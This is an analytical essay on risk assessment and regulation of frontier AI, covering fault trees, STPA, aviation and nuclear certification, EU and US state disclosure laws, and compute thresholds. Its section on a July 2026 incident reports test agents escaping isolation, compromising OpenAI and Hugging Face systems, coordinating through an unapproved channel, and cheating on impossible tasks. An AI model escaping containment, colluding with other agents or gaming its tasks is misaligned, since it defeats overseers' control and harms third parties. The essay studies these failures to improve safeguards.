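People can also weaken several barriers at once. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe how this could happen at a company whose programmers use an AI agent. One set of policies governs the programmers, the agent, the code reviews and the monitoring. Over months, exceptions to the permissions accumulate, staff remove alarms that have never caught anything, and reviewers have more code to check in the same time. Each change seems reasonable, but they all reduce control, and all result from the same pressure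 to get work done. Carlucci and colleagues call this "correlated control drift". A model upgrade can have a similar effect overnight if the monitoring is still calibrated to the old model.

### Adding up the whole risk

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines many such analyses into an estimate for the whole system. The analysts list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each occurs. They then follow each event through the barriers that might stop it, often with a fault tree for each barrier, and estimate the harm if all of them fail. In its simplest form, the total is

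R = Σ fᵢ pᵢ cᵢ,

where fᵢ is how often starting event i occurs, pᵢ the probability that the barriers fail to stop it, and cᵢ the resulting harm. A full assessment also reports the individual accident sequences and the uncertainty in each estimate. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, trace the method's rise to the Apollo space programme. Nuclear engineers use it to find the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core, and then add protection where it would help most.

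Before training, any risk estimate for the invented service would be very uncertain. An assessor might think that each filter will miss between one attack in 10,000 and one in 100, and that between 1% and 50% of failures will have a common cause. The chance that both filters fail could then be between about one in a million and one in 200.

### When every part works

Some accidents happen although no part has broken. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), the examples of failures that came at least partly from unexpected interactions between working parts include Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 crashes linked to the MCAS flight-control software. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for accidents of this kind by treating safety as a problem of control. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*,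 sets out its four stages:

1. List the losses that the people concerned want to avoid, and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what information comes back.
3. For each command, work out whether it could cause a hazard if someone fails to give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it in force for too long or too short a time.
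4. Find out how each of these unsafe commands could come about, for example through a missing signal or a conflict between goals.

STPA produces causal stories and safety requirements, but no probabilities. In the invented sheet, "stop this session" is an obvious order to examine, but the sheet lists nobody who can give it. The log could provide the necessary information, but nobody is assigned to read it. If the developer appointed someone, an analyst at the third stage would consider whether the order could arrive after the command it was meant to stop had already run.

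Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. According to Google, they found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is a good result for a small effort, although Google's judgement was made in hindsight and concerns conventional software.

### How regulators approve reactors and aircraft

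In the United States, a company that wants a reactor design certified submits a detailed description and a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The design must also satisfy fixed rules, whatever the calculated probabilities. For example, essential safety systems must still work after any single component fails. Later, inspections and tests confirm that the finished plant matches the approved design.

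In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five sectors combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks.

Aviation regulators approve aircraft by type. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be so rare that nobody expects one during the entire service life of all aircraft of that type. A modern fleet makes 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each in that time, so the limit is roughly one such failure in a billion flight hours.

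Testing alone cannot show that a system will run for a billion hours without failing. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without a failure is about one half. A billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Regulators therefore also rely on an examination of the design. The developer has to show that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the finished system follows the specification, and that anything extra in the system is harmless.

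If this gives experts strong grounds to believe that the system has no faults, testing becomes much more informative. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that n hours without failure can then support confidence in about 10n more. A manufacturer that expects 100,000 flying hours in the first year would need only 10,000 hours of testing, and each year's experience would then help to justify the next. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to understand the design of a machine learning system well enough for this. Without that understanding, if 1,000 test sessions of the invented service ran without failure, the odds would be even that the next 1,000 would too, and customers would start that many in 43 seconds.

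Aviation regulators are making plans for learned components, such as software that recognises a runway in a camera image. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. The developer defines the conditions in which the component will operate, shows that the training data cover them, controls and records the training, and gathers evidence that the model works on new data. EASA published guidance on this approach in 2024 and more detailed proposals for consultation in November 2025. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap in 2024 that sets out planned work rather than approval rules. The roadmap distinguishes components that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and it favours introducing learned components gradually, starting with lower-risk uses.

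Learning assurance suits a runway detector because engineers can list the relevant kinds of weather, light and camera angle. A similar list would be hard to make for the invented model, because its users could ask for almost any program, on any computer, for any purpose.

### What the methods require

The classical methods depend on a specified function, separable parts, known failure rates and a list of hazards. The software around a trained model often meets these requirements, but the model itself mostly doesn't.

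Engineers say a system has failed when it departs from its specified or expected behaviour. Failure is easy to identify when an isolated container is supposed to block a network connection, because it either blocks the connection or doesn't. A specification such as "Follow the user's instructions" is much less exact, and the earlier results on written specifications showed that AI judges often disagree about whether an answer complies.

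Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the figures. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can yet do this with a neural network. An assessor can treat the invented model as one box in a fault tree, next to the filters and the command line, but the tree then shows nothing of what happens inside the model, the most important part of the system.

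Failure rates are a problem even for ordinary software. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that FMEA and fault trees were developed around hardware, whose parts fail randomly, at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design and only a design change removes them. A filter's failure rate therefore depends on what users type. It could be one in 1,000 for one group of customers and close to 1 for an attacker who has found a phrase that works. Jones and colleagues' method can estimate rare failures of a language model, but only once the model exists and only for requests like those in the test.

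The list of hazards is also incomplete. A new medicine may damage the liver, but doctors already know how to recognize that damage and count cases. With frontier AI, according to *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), analysts would have to assign probabilities to kinds of harm that nobody has yet thought of.

An assessor can still analyze the system despite these gaps. Building the fault tree revealed the missing check on commands and required no knowledge of the weights. But the assessor shouldn't give the model a failure rate of one in a million just to complete the calculation.

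### Does a general-purpose model have a risk of its own?

Khlaaf argues that a system's risk depends on how and where it is used. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow. Developers of these cars therefore define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car should work properly. Khlaaf wants developers of other AI systems to do the same, and to assess the risks of a general-purpose model separately for each intended use. Regulators don't certify a "generic" vehicle for every purpose, and she thinks it would be unproductive to begin by evaluating a model for all conceivable tasks.

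This argument is strong where it concerns the severity of harm. The same programming mistake might spoil a video game or give a hospital patient the wrong dose. The invented sheet's entry on intended users, "Professional software developers", covers both cases. To estimate the harm, an assessor has to ask what the customers are building.

But people can use a general-purpose model in ways its developer did not intend, including to commit crimes. For example, a model could help someone attack a bank even if none of its customers work in banking. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* suggests starting instead from what the system knows, what it can do and what its tools let it reach, and working forward to possible harm. The assessor also works backward from serious harms to the abilities they would require.

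Khlaaf's approach suits the company that builds the model into a particular product, because that company knows the purpose and can restrict it. The model's developer also has to consider the model's abilities, since only the developer can act before anyone has chosen a use. Its assessment will be less precise, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* allows for this by using broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, for likelihood and severity. The paper also provides a workbook where assessors record their evidence and assumptions, and that generates a report card of the estimated risks.

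The estimated probability of a scenario is still uncertain when assessors use broad bands for each step. If there are five steps and the probability of each could be ten times too high or too low, the overall estimate could be wrong by a factor of up to 100,000 in either direction. The record of assumptions may be more useful than the estimate itself, because another assessor can see which step to dispute.

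### Attempts on frontier AI

Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The analysis covered technical faults, pressures within the company and mistakes by human reviewers, and found several causes of failure that the sketch had not made explicit. The sketch was never meant to be complete, and Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The result suggests that a fixed procedure helps people notice what an informal discussion would miss, though it doesn't show that the procedure finds everything.

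Carlucci and colleagues come closest to the position of an outside assessor. They analysed an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent internally, which they based on laws and on documents published by real developers. This public information was enough to identify plausible hazards, although they had feared it would be too limited.

Alongside STPA, they used a related method that looks for missing responsibilities in an early plan, and found about 50 gaps. For example, the public documents describe the power to pause or restrict a model without naming anyone who holds it. They name an official who can approve temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody responsible for narrowing its use. (Companies may have assigned these tasks without saying so.) The STPA found that an order to stop the agent could come too late if the warning is slow to arrive or the decision takes too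 long. A third method examined how ordinary work can weaken safeguards over time. It identified the drift described above and the risk that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code will simply confirm the explanation.

The team decided against the classical methods. Fault trees assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have, and FMEA is poor at finding interactions. The team also had no past catastrophes from which to estimate probabilities. They didn't rank their hazards, because estimates from public documents alone would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". Other analysts might have produced a different list from the same sources, and only someone inside a company could check whether the hazards exist there.

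Touzet and colleagues want numerical estimates of risk despite these difficulties. They argue that scenarios without estimates can't help anyone weigh risks, costs and benefits. They also criticise the opposite habit of measuring a model's abilities without tracing how those abilities would lead to harm. A risk model should take inputs such as a score on a hacking test and produce a likelihood and an amount of harm. They propose that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They also want firm guarantees against the worst outcomes, as in nuclear power. They concede that nobody can give such guarantees for today's opaque models, and call for research into provably safe systems.

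The proposal in *Dark Speculation* deals with the incomplete list of hazards. It borrows a simple model from insurance, in which the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. The average total is the expected number of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss from each. An analyst who estimates that number only from past events will enter zero for every kind of catastrophe that has not yet happened.

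Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team regularly write detailed scenarios of possible disasters and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism, such as estimating their losses from an imaginary radioactive bomb in Atlanta. Detailed scenarios can also calm exaggerated fears, because a scenario that requires many unlikely steps should receive a low probability. Carpenter and colleagues base their case for the method on a mathematical model, and they accept that some harms would remain unimagined. Underwriters assessing an unprecedented AI disaster would also lack the records that make ordinary insurance estimates reliable.

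### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lets readers check, with hindsight, which assumptions in the design were wrong.

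OpenAI had tested the isolated environments and relied on them to hold. In a fault tree, such tests would justify a low failure rate for the barrier, but a more capable model that actively looks for weaknesses can make that rate far higher. Wisakanto and colleagues had warned in 2025 that AI systems could fail in ways that no one had put in the diagram.

The test also relied on the agents, the running copies of the models, working separately. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments were in contact through an unapproved channel. If each agent had a one-in-10,000 chance (an invented figure) of finding a way out by itself, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 11%. A success would usually free only one agent if they were separate, but it could free them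 all if they could share what they found.

Other barriers were missing. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards of its public products and without its monitors of the models' written reasoning. In later experiments, the instructions and software used in ChatGPT made the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. In both cases, OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards and already knew what to look for.

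People had seen warning signs weeks before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff looked into one alert and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. An internal team's earlier observation had not reached the leaders who handled a later security problem.

The most serious error was treating isolation as sufficient while the other protections were off. An analysis on paper could have identified this, since "the isolation fails" is an obvious top event and its branch of the tree would have had no second barrier. Analysts also routinely check whether supposedly separate systems share infrastructure, as these did. In June 2026, a month before the breach, Carlucci and colleagues listed late orders to stop, delayed warnings and safeguards too weak for the model's abilities. They were studying coding agents at work,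 but these entries also apply to agents under test.

Even the reason the models cheated was partly foreseeable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. The agents rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came from those 198. Reward hacking was already well known, so an assessor who saw a plan to give persistent agents impossible tasks could have predicted that some of the agents would cheat.

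It is much less likely that anyone would have predicted 1,200 agents working together against another company, or put a sensible probability on it. "Isolation fails" might also have been just one of a hundred hazards listed. Listing it would still have been useful, because running the monitors during the tests too was a fairly easy response that didn't depend on a probability. OpenAI now requires this for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

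An assessment of the products that OpenAI's customers use would have missed this incident, because no customer was involved. Khlaaf's method could cover such a case if the developer treated its own testing as a use with its own operating conditions. The invented sheet describes only the finished service, so an assessor should ask for another row stating which tools the model will have during training and testing, which safeguards will be on, and who can stop a run.

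## What developers must file and what a regulator can infer from it

An outside assessor can work only with the documents a developer releases. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have laws that require developers of the largest models to release some, but most of these filings arrive after training has started. Before then, an EU regulator gets little more than a compute figure for the new model, a New York regulator gets the names of the company's owners, and a California regulator gets nothing about the model.

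### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means abilities great enough to endanger public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This count includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating artificial training text.

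A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the Commission told them in its July 2025 guidelines to estimate the total before the main pretraining run begins. The invented model would use 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold, so its developer would have to notify the Commission before training. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notification among the duties that have applied since 2 August 2025.

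The notification only has to show that the model meets the threshold. A developer may include arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but any arguments made before training would have to rely on forecasts.

The technical documentation is far more detailed. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) requires it to cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, kinds of input and output, and licence. The documentation must also describe the training method, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data, the compute and the energy used. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must add its evaluations and their results, any adversarial testing and fine-tuning, and how the software components fit together. This would fill many of the gaps in the invented sheet. For instance, the developer would have to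 replace the entry "web pages, books, scientific papers and program code" with an account of where the data came from and how it selected them.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the developer has to send this file only on request, either to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The file must contain test results, so it can't be complete before the model exists.

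A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's broad duties into specific ones, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. For models with systemic risk, signatories agree to provide a safety framework and a model report.

The framework covers the whole company and is due within four weeks of the notification. In it, the company explains how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks. The company also defines risk tiers, which are levels of danger usually described by what a model could do. For each type of risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. It may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it must state its assumptions.

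A regulator can later check these estimates against what happened. Suppose the invented developer puts the chance of reaching the next hacking tier within a year at 70%. The regulator could learn little from that one forecast, whether or not it came true. But if only three of ten forecasts made at 70% came true, the AI Office would have good reason to distrust the next. Collecting enough forecasts would take years, because a company that made one a year for each of four types of risk would have only 20 after five years.

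The model report covers one model and is due by the time of its release. It describes the architecture, training and test results, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also describe how the developer intends the model to behave, which is the subject of a policy brief listed on the page for GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim version on time, so the AI Office may receive the complete safety argument after the public has started using the model.

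Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these requirements. It can demand the technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance, and it can get access to a model to test it. It can require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California

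California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, the count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The invented model's pretraining comes to 38% of the threshold, so the developer would have to use another 6.2 × 10^25 operations on later training to reach it, 1.6 times as many as pretraining used. That would be a lot, but a reader can't quite rule it out because the sheet gives no figure for reinforcement learning.

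The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that covers ten matters, including how it sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside testers and how it protects the weights from theft. The company must follow its framework, but the law doesn't set the thresholds, so both cautious and careless companies could comply.

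A company must report on a particular model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to outsiders for more than testing or development. The report states the model's intended uses and any restrictions, and summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

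California's list does not require companies to disclose the parameter count, the architecture, the data or the compute, and they may redact trade secrets. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold has to publish even less, and readers can learn little about the model's danger from the required items: the company's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, and the permitted uses.

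The law leaves a gap in reporting before deployment. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with the intention of passing 10^26 operations, but it doesn't have to tell the state that it has started. If a large company then uses the model internally, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the resulting catastrophic risk, normally every three months. A company could therefore use a model internally for weeks before any official receives information about it.

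Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's law, including the threshold of 10^26 operations and the revenue limit. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each matter in its framework, a phrase missing from California's text. It also shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The highest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be fined.

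New York also requires a filing before training. A large company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but need not mention any model. The office can prescribe the statement's form and content, so it may be able to ask for more.

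In Illinois, SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide for businesses. These audits are unlikely to give early warning about a new model, because they follow the calendar rather than the training schedule. They also check whether a company has followed the rules, and a company can do so and still build a dangerous model. Apart from these audits, the three state laws rely on the same tools, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

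| Filing | When it is due | Who sees it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 operations | European Commission | a plan, mainly its compute |
| EU safety framework (Code of Practice) | within four weeks of the notification | AI Office | the company's procedures |
| EU technical documentation | on request | AI Office, national authorities | the design and the tests of the trained model |
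| EU model report (Code of Practice) | by release, with a short extension possible | AI Office | a tested model |
| California framework | continuously, with a yearly review | the public | the company's procedures |
| California transparency report | by release | the public | a tested model, in summary |
| California internal-use summary | every three months | Office of Emergency Services | risks from models already in use |
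| New York disclosure statement | before development, then every two years | state AI office | owners and contacts |
| New York framework and reports | as in California | as in California, with the state AI office as recipient | as in California |
| Illinois audit | yearly from 2028 | an independent auditor | the company's compliance |

### What the invented model's compute tells a regulator

Officials in Brussels receive a notification from the developer, but officials in Sacramento do not. Suppose the notification gives only a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. From that figure, an official can estimate the loss at roughly 1.8 to 1.95, about as well as someone with the full sheet. The official can also tell that the developer is well funded and that the model will probably have broad abilities.

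The scaling law, with the constants that Hoffmann's team published and the sheet's 40 tokens per parameter, gives a loss of 1.85 for a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25, 1.82 for the invented model and 1.80 for a model at California's threshold of 10^26. Loss falls smoothly across this range, and nobody has shown that a dangerous ability appears at any of the three points. The legislators who chose the thresholds didn't claim to have found such a point.

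The official also learns nothing about the clearest fault in the sheet, a command line that can access the web without human approval. A developer could build the same product around a model trained with a tenth of the compute, and it would have the same fault but fall below both thresholds.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for thresholds of this kind in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More compute tends to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. Compute is also easy to quantify, developers can calculate it before training, and outsiders can check it to some extent because large training runs need large data centres. A high threshold exempts small companies, which can't afford such runs. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators use compute only as a first filter, to decide where to look more closely.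 They don't think it should determine by itself which safeguards a model needs.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of research at Cohere's non-profit lab, argued that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed compute threshold to work well. Better data, fine-tuning and more computing when the model is used can all make it more capable without much more training. She gives the example of LLaMA-3 8B, which surpassed the much larger Falcon 180B a year after Falcon's 2023 release. The two models differ less in training compute than in parameter count, because LLaMA-3 8B learned from far more text, but by the usual formula its training still took only about a fifth of Falcon's compute.

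Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025, because OpenAI had found that post-training gave better returns than a larger pretraining run. OpenAI hasn't published either figure. If the estimate is right, a compute threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted GPT-5, the stronger model. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, so the reversal may have been temporary.

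The examples are a stronger objection to a high threshold than to a low one. A regulator who sets a low threshold will still catch most efficient models and can dismiss the harmless ones after a closer look, though this means more work for everybody. But some dangerous models may need very little training. A specialised model of biological sequences, for example, might pose a serious risk after a small training run. A threshold low enough to catch every dangerous model would also cover many university projects and small companies.

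Hooker would prefer thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk. California has taken a step in that direction by requiring its Department of Technology to report each year, from January 2027, on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both criteria favour a definition based on compute. A score on a hacking test would be a better indication of danger, but a company can't submit one before training the model.

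### A screening example

Once the files arrive, the regulator still has to decide which models deserve a closer look. Imagine 1,000 filed models, of which 5% are dangerous, and reviewers who read only the documents. They flag 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the rest. (All three rates are invented.)

They will flag 45 of the 50 dangerous models and 190 of the 950 others. The share of flagged models that are dangerous is

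P(dangerous | flagged) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)) = 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.19) ≈ 19%,

where b is the share of all models that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous models that the reviewers flag, and f the share of harmless models that they flag by mistake. Four out of five flagged models are harmless, although the reviewers miss only one dangerous model in ten. The harmless ones dominate because there are 19 times as many of them to begin with.

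| Assumption | Models flagged | Share of these that are dangerous | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| as above | 235 | 19% | 5 of 50 |
| only 1% of models are dangerous | 207 | 4% | 1 of 10 |
| 20% of models are dangerous | 340 | 53% | 20 of 200 |
| reviewers flag only 5% of harmless models | 93 | 49% | 5 of 50 |

A flag can therefore justify a test but not a ban, since a ban would be wrong about 80% of the time. If the regulator tests only the flagged models, it avoids 765 tests but misses five dangerous models. Some reading is enough to reduce the share of dangerous models from one in 20 before the review to about one in 153 among the unflagged models.

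A second stage would have errors of its own. If each stage catches 90% of the dangerous models that reach it, the two together catch 81%, and nearly one in five gets through. The combined figure could be higher if the stages tend to miss the same models, or lower if they tend to miss different ones.

The error rates of real reviewers are unknown, and a regulator would find it hard to learn them from its own filings. With 20 filings a year, the example implies that reviewers would see one dangerous model a year and miss one a decade. The regulator could measure the rates sooner by giving reviewers the design documents of models that others have already tested, with the names and results removed, and counting their mistakes. The rates could also get worse with time, because companies write the documents themselves and would soon learn which entries attract attention.

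### What companies have filed

*Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, came out in November 2026, a little over a year after SB 53 passed. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating too early may lock in bad policy but waiting too long may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime by letting companies choose their own safety practices and requiring them to disclose the results. The report treats several basic questions as open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

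OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows what a company discloses under these rules. It is both the company's SB 53 framework and the public summary of its EU Code framework. It defines three tiers for each of three areas: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. In the second hacking tier, a model can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or automate finding and exploiting practically important weaknesses. In the third, it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

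According to the document, OpenAI treats the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. It calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory and has no finished tiers for harmful manipulation.

A regulator can use OpenAI's framework to ask whether the company followed its own procedure, but would find it much harder to predict from it what the next model will do. The framework doesn't describe a particular model or give dates for its tiers, and its pages on accepting risk set no maximum probability of harm. The final decision on a threshold is a "holistic judgment", so two careful people could follow the procedure and disagree about the same model. The risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has deployed to outsiders, but cover internal models only "in some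 cases". The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in the internal group, since they were still being tested and had no outside users.

Even the duty to report incidents may not have covered that breach. Unless it injured someone or did a billion dollars' worth of damage, it could count as a critical safety incident in California only if a model had deceived its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. The deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk and to have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and lawyers could dispute each of these conditions.

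Critics had complained about weak enforcement well before then. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the state to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague agreement. The Carnegie report is more favourable and calls SB 53 a critical first step, which seems fair for a law whose stated purpose is to increase transparency.

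California has since passed two laws that create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary state credential for independent verification organisations. Developers still don't have to hire an auditor, although an audit can help reduce their legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

### Who knows what

The developer knows far more about its model than any regulator. It has the losses from its small training runs and the curve fitted to them. It knows which tricks earlier models learned during reinforcement learning, how often those models broke the written specification, and which alarms its staff ignored. The developer has to include very little of this in its filings, apart from some test results.

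In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The suit alleges a public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and Bonta calls the breach one of 80 known incidents. California regulates OpenAI and has one of the strictest disclosure laws in the country, but the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's complaint that the full extent of the company's violations is unknown because OpenAI hasn't been transparent. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. A court has yet to test these claims.

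Governments have information that developers lack. Their intelligence services may know which groups are trying to attack power stations, what those groups can already do and where they get stuck. OpenAI's framework acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development "outside of a classified context". Government information also helps in applying the phrase "reasonably hardened targets". A developer can measure whether its model breaks into a test network, but a government is better placed to know how many hospitals and waterworks are defended no better than that network.

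Neither developers nor intelligence analysts can estimate the risk well alone. A developer might report that a model completes 12% of its simulated attacks and consider this reassuring, but an analyst who knows of a group that can make a hundred attempts would not. If the analyst can't tell the developer about the group, and the developer is only required to report a summary of its tests, nobody considers the success rate and the group's capacity together.

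An auditor could pass some information from the developer to the regulator, provided the company can't choose a lenient one. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so they can keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports the remark and the recommendations an expert panel made to the governor in November. The panel suggests that California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself. It also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and making developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The legislature would have to pass most of these proposals.

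The panel's list doesn't include the small training runs. If a developer had to submit the losses from those runs before the main run, along with its forecast for the final model and the forecast's likely error, officials could compare the forecast with the result a few months later. The developer would already have these figures. If the forecast was far off, officials would know before anyone outside the company used the model that the run had not gone as planned.

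## Deciding whether to proceed when the file does not settle the risk

Some of the danger from a model begins before its developer can test it thoroughly. Thieves can copy the weights as soon as they exist. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, and a company may use a new model to work on its own code long before any customer sees it. Somebody therefore has to decide whether a training run may start while the file still consists mostly of forecasts.

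In the incidents of summer 2026, the harm came from the companies' own experiments, before any outsider had access to the models, so rules about releases would not have prevented it. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, call this a new problem for public policy and want legal rules for development itself.

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but can't foresee its harms. Once the harms are plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

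The *International AI Safety Report* also describes the "evidence dilemma" that the Carnegie report raised over SB 53, the choice between regulating too early and too late. Collingridge worried that society would come to depend on a technology before anyone understood it, while the evidence dilemma concerns harm that occurs before there is proof of the risk. Frontier training raises both problems, because the best evidence about a model comes from the training run whose safety is in question.

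More research would help, but Karnofsky thought it could easily take decades to mature (*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, 2024). He suggested that companies meanwhile adopt rough safety practices early and revise them often, much as they do with their products. Critics would then focus less on how rigorous the first version was and more on how often the company improved it. This seems sensible for procedures, which a company can correct next month, but less helpful for a training run, because a company can't recall the model's weights if they are stolen.

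### What a developer can argue before a run

Other industries make such decisions with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and makers of cars and medical systems now use it too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes it for decisions to develop a frontier model, including its design and training, as well as for decisions to deploy one.

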